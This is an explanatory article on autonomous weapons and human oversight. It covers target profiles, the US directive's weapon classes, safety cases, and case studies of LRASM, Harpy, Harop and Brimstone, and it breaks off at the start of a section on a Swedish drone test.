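# Autonomous engagement in missiles, ship defences and fighter sensor fusion: where human oversight ends and what safety cases exist

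## How a weapon engages a target and where people decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles on its own, entered service in 1980, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Landmines and naval mines are older and much cruder examples.

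*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and that an operator who can intervene watches almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. The paper also warns that militaries are widening the range of targets and bringing artificial intelligence into targeting. Some fighter aircraft now use machine learning to identify distant contacts for the pilot. This software does not fire weapons, but its identification of a contact may lead the pilot to fire.

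### The engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result. Armed forces divide it in different ways. NATO's sequence for urgent targets, as Sari lists it, is find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A finer division into eight steps makes it easier to see who does what.

In an invented example, a frigate is escorting a tanker through a strait when its radar picks up an object low over the water, 20 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second. If the object is a missile, the crew has 80 seconds before it hits. A second object appears behind it, and a friendly helicopter is due back at about the same time.

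| Step | What a machine may do | What a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Separate the object's radar echo from the echoes of the waves | Notice the echo on a screen |
| Track | Link successive echoes into one path and compute speed and heading | Correct a track that has jumped from one object to another |
| Identify | Compare speed, height and radio emissions with stored descriptions and label the object "missile" | Weigh the label against other knowledge, such as the helicopter's return time |
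| Select | Rank the two objects and pick the one that will arrive first | Pick one of them as the target |
| Authorise | Apply a permission that the captain gave earlier, by switching on an automatic mode | Approve this particular shot |
| Fire | Compute the best moment and launch an interceptor missile | Press the firing key |
| Guide | Steer the interceptor with its own seeker | Steer it by radio, or order it to break off |
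| Assess | Check whether the track has vanished, and fire again if it has not | Judge the result and decide about a second shot |

Whether the captain gives permission early or late, it has to fit the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what a force may fire. Software has no authority of its own, and in automatic mode it carries out a decision a person made before the object appeared.

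The eight steps overlap in real weapons, and "select" is the hardest to define. Sari shows that in military doctrine, selection means gradually narrowing down many candidates, with no single moment of choice. A captain who tells the system to engage anti-ship missiles makes part of the selection, and the software completes it by finding one. Lawyers and diplomats still dispute how this division affects the duty to verify a target.

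### How a machine tells what an object is

A sensor detects a signal, such as a radar echo, and a person or a computer then has to work out what produced it. The military calls this combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and often what type it is.

One aid is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. The frigate sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the object might be a civilian aircraft without the military code or the friendly helicopter with a broken transponder.

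Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one track and one estimate of what the object is. The frigate's radar measures distance and speed, an infrared camera measures heat, and a receiver picks up radio emissions. Together they may answer a question that none of them can answer alone. But the software must first establish that all the measurements come from the same object. If it joins the radar track of one object to the emissions of another, the crew sees a single symbol labelled with the wrong identity.

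Automatic target recognition is software that classifies an object from sensor data as a type of target or as something else. Its output may be only a label on a screen, or it may trigger the shot. Even a label can strongly influence an officer's decision because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. An officer with 80 seconds left and the word "missile" beside the track has little time to check the label and perhaps nothing independent to check it against, but the officer's approval will still appear in the ship's log as a human decision.

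A weapon that attacks based on its own sensor data needs a target profile, a stored description that the data must match before the weapon applies force. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, describes the process. Sensors produce data, the weapon analyses the data, and it applies force if the data meet the profile's conditions. The profile is based on weight in many landmines, heat and shape in some anti-armour munitions, sound in certain torpedoes, and radar signature in certain counter-missile systems.

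A profile describes a pattern in the data, which never corresponds exactly to the intended target. In Article 36's illustration, an anti-personnel mine goes off under anything heavier than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150. The anti-personnel mine is designed for soldiers, but most children also weigh more than 10 kilograms. A profile based on engine heat fits a civilian lorry as well as an armoured vehicle, and a commander who does not know this cannot judge what the weapon will do on a road that both use. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose data fit imperfectly. If they leave it broad, the commander has to be stricter about where the weapon operates.

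Autonomous weapons "may, but need not" rely on artificial intelligence, according to the ICRC. In a pressure mine, the stiffness of a spring can set the target profile. Many autonomous weapons use fixed rules or signal matching. Engineers set a weight, a speed or a radio signature, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that. Anyone with access to the design can read the conditions, predict which objects will meet them, and test just above and just below each threshold.

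With machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, often with the right answer attached, and training adjusts a large set of numbers until the program sorts the examples well. The profile is then contained in those numbers, so no engineer can point to a line of code that defines a warship. The program may recognise a ship from an angle that no rule-writer thought of. It may also fail on an image that looks ordinary to a sailor, and engineers cannot predict which image by reading the design. Developers usually freeze the numbers before the weapon enters service. The ICRC objects most strongly to systems that keep learning after activation, because their users cannot foresee what will trigger a strike.

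### Three classes of weapon

The usual definitions come from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let a person intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

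The same launcher on the frigate could fall into any of the three categories. It is semi-autonomous if an officer selects the object and the interceptor homes in on it unaided. It is operator-supervised if the captain switches on the automatic mode and an officer monitors it, ready to press the stop button. If there is no way to stop it, the launcher is autonomous and unsupervised.

A semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The U.S. Department of Defense also counts "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous. For these, it relies on crew procedures meant to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches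 on.

A "specific target group" can be a particular flotilla or tank formation, but a model of tank is too general. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, points out that the boundary is harder to draw once targets move. Suppose a commander sends drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

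The classes differ by the job people give the machine. The United States has told the UN that its definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, partly because a technical standard would soon go out of date. An order can therefore move a weapon from one class to another without any change to its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

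Officials and journalists often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons respectively, but they fit only loosely. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop", although no one may be able to influence it after launch. The primer also treats supervised and autonomous weapons as separate categories, whereas the directive counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. "In the loop" covers both an officer who studies a target for an hour and an officer who presses a key within two seconds because the target is labelled "missile". The phrase doesn't specify which decision the person made or how much time and information they had.

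### Before the shot, at the shot and after it

People can control an engagement at three points. Beforehand, they can write the target profile and set limits on the weapon's use. They can also approve the particular shot, or stop the weapon after it has begun to act. Many weapons combine these kinds of control, in very unequal proportions.

Article 36 explains that the work beforehand matters so much because a sensor-driven weapon strikes when and where it detects something that matches a target description. A gunner who fires an ordinary shell chooses the time and place, but a commander who activates this weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object sets off the strike. For this reason the ICRC holds that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is feasible only if they tightly limit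 the types of target, the area and the duration.

The frigate's captain might permit automatic fire only at objects that are flying low, heading for one of the two ships and moving faster than 200 metres a second, and only for the next hour. The system will then not fire automatically on the helicopter, even if the recognition software mislabels it, because the helicopter cannot fly that fast. But a friendly jet returning low and fast towards the frigate meets every condition, and unless the captain has thought of this beforehand, only a later check can stop the system from firing on it.

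A person's judgement is closest to the facts of an engagement when they approve the individual shot. The value of that approval depends on the person's time, information and willingness to doubt the screen. An officer who sees only the fused symbol, and cannot compare the track with the helicopter's flight plan, may have nothing to add.

A supervisor can halt the system before it fires or between shots. Stopping a shot already in flight requires a working radio link and a munition that can break off or destroy itself, and shells from a gun can do neither. If a gun opens fire when an object is 2 kilometres away and approaching at 250 metres a second, impact is eight seconds away. An officer who notices a mistake during that time can stop further firing but cannot recall the shells already fired. The usefulness of a stop button therefore depends on how many seconds the supervisor has to use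 it.

### What a safety case is

Whoever sets the limits or approves the shot needs grounds for trusting the machine to behave as expected. In Britain, these are formally set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard that the UK Ministry of Defence can write into its contracts, defines a safety case in nearly those words and extends it to people and procedures as well as equipment.

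For the frigate, one claim might be that the automatic mode will not fire on friendly helicopters during escort duty. The argument would cover the speed limit, the IFF check and the officer at the stop button, and explain why all three are unlikely to fail together. The evidence would include trials, an analysis of how each part can fail, and records from ships already at sea. The UK Ministry of Defence also requires engineering work that could find counter-evidence, meaning facts that suggest the system does not meet its safety requirements.

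A test report is one part of a safety case and records what happened in particular trials. Suppose the automatic mode goes through 200 trial runs with a helicopter present and never fires on it. If the runs are independent, that result is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate as high as about 1.5 per cent per run. If all 200 took place in calm weather, the crew has learned little about storms. The safety case has to include reasons for thinking the trials resemble the strait, and an account of what covers the conditions that nobody tried.

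Machine learning makes that argument harder to write. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that this may not be possible with learned software, and in that case it asks the contractor for a different argument.

In a legal review, states must determine whether a weapon can be used in accordance with the law of war, as the ICRC sets out. This overlaps with the safety case, since the law forbids weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target. But a weapon that passes its legal review could still shoot down a friendly helicopter every few years, and the safety case has to show whether that risk is acceptable.

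Outsiders rarely see a full safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes the safety case as all of a project's safety information and the report as its summary. Under the 2023 standard, even the ministry may not receive the full safety case unless the contract provides for it. The lack of a published safety case is therefore poor evidence that none exists, but it means the public cannot check one.

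Anyone judging a particular weapon, or the identification software in an aircraft, needs answers to four questions:

1. Who chose the target? A person may have picked this very object, or only a description that the machine then matched to whatever it found.
2. What did the machine match? The answer includes the sensor data, the profile, and whether fixed rules or a trained program made the comparison.
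3. When did the last chance to stop come, and did anyone have the time and the information to use it?
4. What evidence supports trusting the system, what form does it take, and who outside the programme can read it?

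## LRASM, an anti-ship missile that finds its assigned ship

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, is an American cruise missile that aircraft launch at warships hundreds of kilometres away. People assign it a target before launch. The target keeps moving during the flight, so the missile has to search for it on arrival. Its software decides which of the ships it detects is the assigned one. The US Navy calls this guidance semi-autonomous. Some critics consider the missile autonomous and want a ban on weapons of its kind.

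Lockheed Martin based LRASM on an older land-attack missile, the JASSM-ER, after the US Pacific Fleet urgently requested an anti-ship missile in 2008. LRASM entered service on the Air Force's B-1B bomber in December 2018 and on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter in November 2019, according to *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a chapter in the annual reports of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). More aircraft are following. D'Urso (2026) reported in *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* that a B-2 stealth bomber fired an LRASM at a target vessel in the Philippine Sea on 27 June 2026. The B-52 is next, according to Newdick (2026) in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles*.

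### From mission planning to impact

The mission-planning screens for LRASM are not public, but published accounts of the flight imply that somebody enters a target, its rough position and a route. The maker's product page, Lockheed Martin's *LRASM*, refers to "gross target cueing data" that the weapon uses to find "its pre-defined target". The missile uses cueing data as the starting point for its search, and they might come from a patrol aircraft that recorded where and when it saw the ship.

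The missile also carries a library of target descriptions, which serve as its target profiles. Public accounts do not make clear whether each entry describes one particular ship or every ship of the same class, and much of the argument about how to label LRASM depends on which it is.

After release, the missile steers by satellite and inertial navigation towards an "initial point", where the search begins. On the way, a passive radio-frequency sensor, which emits no signals of its own, listens for radars and other transmitters. According to TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*, the missile can change course by itself if it detects an air defence that the planners did not know about. The person who approved the route has therefore not approved every course the missile might take.

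During this phase, a data link can send the missile updates, including a newer position for the target. At some point the missile switches to guidance from its own sensors. The radio sensor can help locate and identify a ship by its emissions. An imaging infrared seeker then forms a heat image, and the software compares it with the stored descriptions. When the software finds a match, the missile descends for its final approach, checks the target again and steers for a chosen point on the hull.

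In the frigate example, identification came before selection and approval. With LRASM, the missile has to detect and identify the ship again on its own after people have selected it and authorised the attack.

How the software makes the comparison is less clear. TWZ describes "pre-programmed parameters", which sounds like fixed rules. In the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Air Force orders artificial intelligence (AI)-enabled anti-ship missiles with imaging infrared sensors* (2025) credits AI software with combining the sensor data and avoiding neutral shipping in crowded waters. Official descriptions mention neither a trained program nor a rule-based one, and DOT&E lists only the sensors.

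### How far a ship can move in half an hour

Suppose a patrol aircraft reports a warship's exact position at the moment a bomber launches an LRASM from 500 kilometres away. Navy Leaders' *Lockheed Martin Hails US Navy Jets Anti-Ship Missile Milestone* (2026) gives the missile's speed as Mach 0.8, or roughly 270 metres a second near the sea surface. On a straight route, the flight takes about 31 minutes. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 28.6 kilometres in that time.

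The ship could turn in any direction, so by the time the missile arrives, the ship could be anywhere within 28.6 kilometres of its reported position. This circle is called the area of uncertainty, and it covers about 2,570 square kilometres (π × 28.6²), roughly the area of Luxembourg.

The circle might also contain 25 other ships. Suppose the software wrongly matches each of them to the target profile 1 per cent of the time, an invented figure because the real rate is not public. If the missile examines every ship and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly rejects all 25 is 0.99²⁵, or 78 per cent, and the chance of at least one false match is 22 per cent.

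The missile can make a false match and still hit the right ship, because the right ship is usually there too. If it meets the 26 ships in random order, always recognises its target and attacks the first match, it hits a wrong ship about 12 per cent of the time. Software that compares all the candidates before choosing should do better. But if the patrol aircraft misidentified the ship and the real target is in another sea, the missile has no correct match to choose instead, and the chance of hitting a wrong ship is the full 22 per cent.

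The least realistic assumption is that all 25 ships are equally easy to reject. A vessel with a hull and radar similar to a destroyer's may often be mistaken for one, while a fishing boat may never be. If one of the 25 is a lookalike that the software confuses with the target half the time, the chance of at least one false match rises to 61 per cent.

A fresh position report helps a great deal, because the area grows with the square of the time since the last one. The figures below are based on a constant density of shipping, exact position reports and, once again, a 1 per cent error rate for every ship.

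| Latest position report | Time until arrival | How far the ship can go | Area of uncertainty | Other ships inside, on average | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes before launch | 51 min | 47.1 km | 6,970 km² | 68 | 49% |
| At launch | 31 min | 28.6 km | 2,570 km² | 25 | 22% |
| Halfway through the flight | 15 min | 14.3 km | 640 km² | 6 | 6% |
| With 50 km left to fly | 3 min | 2.9 km | 26 km² | 0.25 | 0.25% |

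The chance of a false match can be one in two or one in 400 for the same missile and software, depending on how old the information is. An update helps less when the target is close to other ships. Lockheed Martin (2013) advertised the ability to destroy specific targets "within a group of ships", but if those ships sail a kilometre or two apart, the missile cannot use a three-minute-old position to distinguish them and has to rely on the profile alone.

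### What the tests have covered

The first free flight took place on 27 August 2013 off southern California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which was developing the missile with the Office of Naval Research, designed the test mainly to check the prototype's flight and sensor performance. According to DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), a B-1 bomber released the missile, and a fighter followed it throughout the flight. The missile followed a planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway, then detected a moving, unmanned 260-foot target ship and hit it at the desired spot with an inert warhead.

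A New York Times article made the test widely known a year later. In *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) wrote that the missile cut off communication with its operators and "decided which of three ships to attack". DARPA's account mentions only the ship that the missile hit. If there were two others, the hit is encouraging but weak evidence that the missile can find its assigned ship, since a random choice among three would be right a third of the time.

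There have been more test flights since then, but the published results give little detail. In fiscal year 2018 (US fiscal years begin on 1 October), the services launched eight missiles from B-1Bs, and DOT&E called that year's limited testing partially successful. The F/A-18 trials that followed had two hardware reliability failures. DOT&E reviewed the first version's tests from 2017 to 2019 as a whole and found "limited operational realism" and multiple hardware and software failures. It recommended that the Navy test the next version under the full range of expected conditions.

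DOT&E recorded three shots of that version, LRASM 1.1, with inert warheads in August and September 2022. The Navy fielded it in November 2023, before its dedicated operational test had begun. In March 2024, a salvo of four was fired at a moving target. From that year's results, DOT&E concluded that the missile could hit its target "under the benign conditions" of the test, but DOT&E had too little data to judge how effective the weapon would be in war. In July 2024 the Navy fired a missile at a ship to measure the damage, but faulty test instruments failed to collect the data.

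The largest test so far took place in March 2025, when F/A-18s launched seven missiles at a moving target. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls the scenario more realistic and more demanding than earlier ones, but still describes the flight conditions up to then as benign. DOT&E planned to complete a classified report containing the results in fiscal 2026, a year later than it first expected.

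By the count in these annual reports, the services launched at least 28 missiles between October 2017 and September 2025. The published summaries do not give the number of other ships near the target or how often the software considered and rejected one, so they provide no evidence for or against the 1 per cent in the example. Even with those details, a few dozen shots would be too few to establish so low a rate.

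The Navy relies on simulation to fill the gap, because a simulation can put a virtual missile through conditions that a test range cannot reproduce. The results count as evidence only if someone has shown that the simulation behaves like the real missile. In 2018 DOT&E warned that this was in doubt, partly because the modellers had difficulty representing the radio sensor correctly. The office's 2026 report still recommends that the Navy finish developing and validating the simulation. The main tool for judging LRASM 1.1 in crowded or hostile waters therefore lacked official acceptance for more than two years after the Navy fielded the missile.

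### The C-3 version and its reported AI

The next version, LRASM C-3, appears to be the first whose AI functions a trade publication has described in some detail. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) reported that C-3 introduces machine learning for planning missions, telling targets apart and coordinating attacks by several missiles. It also reported that the missile has a range of nearly 1,000 miles and a link to military satellites.

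Neither DOT&E's 2026 report nor HigherGov's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Weapon Development*, a summary of the Navy's budget request for 2026, mentions AI in connection with the C-3. The report lists a longer range, communication beyond the line of sight and a better target library, and the summary lists range, survivability and communications. The range is also uncertain, since the Navy budget documents that TWZ quotes give only the range of the JASSM-ER, reportedly up to 600 miles. The magazine may have had better information than the public documents, or it may have called ordinary software AI.

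If the learned software exists, it matters most in telling targets apart, where its unpredictable errors could send the missile at the wrong ship. A longer range would also give the software more ships to tell apart. A missile that flies 1,000 miles at 270 metres a second takes 99 minutes, during which a ship at 30 knots can travel 92 kilometres. The ship could then be anywhere in an area of about 26,600 square kilometres, ten times the area for the 500-kilometre flight. Over such distances the missile would depend heavily on fresh position reports, which may be one reason for the new data link.

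The Navy planned to field the C-3 in the summer of 2024. By the time of DOT&E's 2026 report, the date had moved to the last quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Everstine, in *U.S. Navy Plans AGM-158C-3, AARGM-ER Fielding In Fall 2026*, reports that the Navy confirmed a delay to that autumn. It is hard to establish from public sources whether the Navy kept to this schedule.

### Whether anyone can redirect or stop it

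Public sources show that people can send new targeting information to an LRASM after launch. Lockheed Martin reported that in the second test, in November 2013, the missile received updates over its data link before it switched to autonomous guidance. *Flight test success for anti-ship cruise missile* (Tomkins, 2015) describes the same sequence in the third test. Such updates can redirect a missile towards a new position for the same target.

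It is less clear whether an operator can assign the missile to a different ship, or tell it to break off because the target has surrendered or turned out to be a ferry. Public descriptions of LRASM do not mention an abort command. The Pentagon does not always keep such a feature secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports, citing Navy data, that users of a smaller weapon, the SDB II glide bomb, can abort a mission after release. LRASM may well have the same function, since it already has the necessary radio, but nobody outside the programme can assume that it does.

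An abort command works only if it can reach the missile. DOT&E presents communication beyond the line of sight as an addition in the C-3, which suggests that earlier versions need a fairly direct path to the transmitter. An aircraft at 10 kilometres altitude has a radio horizon of about 410 kilometres. If it stayed at the launch point in the worked example, it could not transmit directly to a missile skimming the sea 500 kilometres away, and another aircraft closer to the target would have to relay the message.

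The Navy also wants LRASM to work without a link. *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a web page from NAVAIR, the command that buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons, lists less dependence on network links and satellite navigation among the missile's advantages. When jamming cuts the link, the last human decision is the launch or the last update that reached the missile. In the example, that decision could come half an hour before impact.

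Lockheed Martin's early plans may have given people a larger role. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that before the flight tests, the company's programme manager, Dick Tate, told a conference that the missile's electronics would permit "man-in-the-loop" guidance in the final phase. Published accounts of the test flights do not describe anyone taking part in that phase.

### Semi-autonomous or autonomous

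In 2013 DARPA and Lockheed Martin both called LRASM "autonomous". NAVAIR now refers to its "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms", and Lockheed Martin's product page describes the missile as "navigating semi-autonomously". The basic sequence has not changed, and the missile still flies a planned route first and searches with its onboard sensors at the end.

These adjectives describe how the missile steers and navigates. The Pentagon's directive instead classifies a weapon by whether an operator selected the target. The classification matters because some autonomous weapons need senior review, which is extra approval from top Pentagon officials.

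The argument for calling LRASM "semi-autonomous" is that a person chose the ship and the missile searches only to recognise it. Frank St. John, a Lockheed Martin vice president, described the missile in those terms before the first test, telling Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would fly to a pre-set area and "look for its specific target autonomously". The directive's rule for fire-and-forget missiles, which it counts as semi-autonomous, supports this reading.

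But the rule depends on the crew keeping other ships out of the seeker's view as far as possible. With an update 50 kilometres out, the example comes close to meeting this condition, because the area of uncertainty contains an average of only 0.25 ships besides the target. With a position report that was already 20 minutes old at launch, the average is 68. The seeker may not see all of them at once, but the crew has done little to ensure that it sees only one ship. It is much harder to argue that the second mission meets the condition, even though the missile and its software are the same.

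The physicist Mark Gubrud objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that US policy treats missiles as semi-autonomous even if they search for targets and "decide on their own that they have found them". Gubrud (2015) called LRASM a notorious example. He also asked what it means for a person to select a target, which might be by name, type, location, physical description or behaviour. In a passage quoted by Lasrick in *Killer Robots In Plato's Cave*, he argued that if human nomination is the only test, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, in a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, asked whether people designate the targets or the systems decide "what is a target".

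Taken literally, Gubrud's objection applies to any missile that locks on after launch, because the missile must identify its target from its own sensor data even if there is only one ship in an empty sea. Few people would say that a missile in that situation had chosen whom to attack. The objection is much stronger where several ships could fit the description, because the software then determines which crew the missile hits.

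If an entry in the target library describes a class of destroyer, and two destroyers of that class are in the area of uncertainty, the software could work perfectly and still match both. Only the reported position distinguishes the ship the commander chose, and if that position is half an hour old, it may not be enough to tell them apart. The missile would then attack a ship of the right type, which the commander may accept, but no person would have selected that individual ship.

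On the public evidence, "semi-autonomous" fairly describes an LRASM mission when the target's position is recent and few similar ships are nearby. The term becomes harder to justify as the position gets older and more ships are in the area, because the commander's choice of a particular ship is increasingly reduced to a description of it. Some other munitions start with only a description and an area to search.

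## Harpy and Brimstone, munitions sent to search an area

Users of Israel's Harpy, and of Britain's Brimstone in one of its modes, choose only a type of target and an area to search, whereas the crew that launches an LRASM has a particular ship in mind. The search area may contain no targets. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can verify a whole class of target in advance. In practice, users control these weapons mainly by limiting the area, time and target type, unless the design also lets a person watch and intervene.

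### Harpy listens for radars

Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that patrols an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds it to destroy the radars of enemy air defences. Each Harpy weighs 135 kilograms, and a battery of three lorries can launch up to 54.

*Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, an article in the trade publication Defense Update, describes a mission by the version in service in the mid-2000s. The crew programs a patrol area as a set of waypoints and tests the seeker against a radar simulator just before launch. The drone flies to the area by itself and can stay for several hours while its seeker searches for radar signals. It compares any signal it detects with a stored library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone goes into a near-vertical dive, homes in on the transmission and detonates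 just above the antenna. If the radar switches off first, the drone can break off and resume its patrol. If it finds no radar during the mission, it destroys itself over an area the planners chose beforehand.

Harpy's target profile is its library of radar signals. An ordinary house or lorry does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so it cannot trigger an attack. But a signal is better evidence of a radar's model than of its owner. If both sides in a war have bought the same model, only the patrol area distinguishes enemy radars from friendly ones. The signal also carries no information about the people and buildings around the antenna.

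IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent", and by the Pentagon's definition it is an autonomous weapon system. The launch is the last human decision described in public accounts. The drone can abandon a dive when it loses the signal, but it does so automatically. The brochure does not list an abort command for the crew, although IAI advertises one for two related munitions.

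The same brochure claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no number of launches, hits or mistakes. IAI uses the same phrase in its brochure for Harop.

### Harop and the person watching the video

Harop is a larger development of Harpy with a camera in place of the radar-homing seeker. Its operator can choose targets over a satellite link while the drone circles, according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* (suppression of enemy air defences). When IAI (2017) announced a naval version, it contrasted the "autonomous" Harpy with the "man-in-the-loop" Harop, whose controllers can approve or abort an attack in real time to avoid harming civilians.

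Harop's camera lets it hunt targets that Harpy would never detect, such as command posts, supply depots and tanks that transmit nothing. Many of these also look like civilian objects, which gives the operator more to do. A supply depot may be hard to tell from a warehouse, and telling them apart may depend on knowledge that the camera cannot record.

It is less certain that a person must approve every Harop attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) says that the munition can search a designated area for up to nine hours, locate and identify targets, and plan its own attack route. It refers to a "man-in-the-loop attack", but also says that remote controllers supervise the weapon and may abort it "if required". Harop is semi-autonomous if the operator has to pick the target, but operator-supervised if it attacks unless somebody objects. In the second case, an inattentive operator or a broken link could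 let an attack proceed rather than prevent it. Sari lists Harop beside Harpy as a system similar to the Phalanx gun, which suggests that it is operator-supervised, while IAI's 2017 announcement supports the semi-autonomous reading.

The smaller Mini Harpy has both kinds of seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of targets whether or not they emit signals. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the company said operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. Both statements can be true if the weapon attacks on its own unless an operator stops it.

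### How rules of engagement changed Brimstone

Brimstone is a 50-kilogram missile that British aircraft fire at vehicles. The Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted it for a war against massed Soviet armour, in which a pilot would not have time to guide a missile to each tank. It entered service in 2005, long after such a war had become unlikely.

The original Brimstone had two modes, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. In direct mode, the pilot designated a target before release. In indirect mode, which the RAF intended for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, the crew programmed the missile to search for vehicles within a bounded area, the "kill box". The seeker emits a narrow radar beam at 94 gigahertz, a frequency high enough to produce a detailed picture. Recognition software evaluates what the radar finds, and the missile tracks and strikes a vehicle inside the box.

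Whether this mode is autonomous depends on what the crew knows is in the box. If they have seen a tank column and drawn the box tightly around it, they have arguably selected a specific target group, and the missile only determines which tank it hits. If they draw the box around a road junction because tanks might pass, the missile selects the target.

The fighters whom British aircraft attacked in Iraq and Afghanistan often drove ordinary vehicles among civilians. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to Brimstone's radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. By this account, new rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which made the self-guiding missile unusable. The RAF therefore had a laser seeker added to the nose. Someone points a laser at the chosen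 vehicle, and the missile homes in on the reflection.

Other sources largely support this account. FlightGlobal reported in September 2011 that the original seeker was incompatible with the rules for current conflicts. The manufacturer, MBDA, makes the same connection in its data sheet *Brimstone* (2017), which offers operator control "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The officials who first confirmed the change did not mention the rules. In June 2008 FlightGlobal quoted the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, as saying that the change would give more capability against current targets, and the UK Ministry of Defence as wanting weapons better suited to their environment. None of these sources quotes the text of the rules.

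The 2008 report says the work was for aircraft over Iraq and, from early 2009, over Afghanistan too. CSIS dates the urgent request to 2007 and the new version's first operational flight, over Iraq, to December 2008. An RAF crew first fired a Brimstone in combat in Afghanistan in June 2009.

The change added a new way for crews to control the missile without removing the old one. On 15 September 2011, RAF Tornados fired about two dozen Brimstones at armoured vehicles near Sebha in Libya, and the radar guided each missile to a separate target. NATO had already located a large concentration of vehicles there, so the situation was much closer to the one the designers had imagined. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) still lists a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. The laser seeker makes it possible to keep a person in the decision, but crews only have to use it if commanders order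 them to, and commanders can give a different order in the next war.

The missile's best-known statistic is of little use for judging the radar search. Defense Media Network gives a "reported success rate of 98 percent" for more than 120 missiles fired in Libya, without explaining who counted or what qualified as a success. According to a mission summary in the same article, crews had fired the missiles one at a time with laser guidance before Sebha, so most of the shots behind the 98 percent were probably at vehicles a person had picked. For the Sebha salvo, the summary reports that seven or eight vehicles were seen burning and more were probably destroyed or damaged. This count of hits is incomplete and doesn't show how often the radar chooses the wrong vehicle.

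### The Swedish test of January 2026

Brimstone is designed to recognise vehicles by radar, whereas a drone tested at Karlskoga in Sweden used a camera and a program trained on examples. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems supplied the software for ALMA, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors's project to develop cheap attack drones, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

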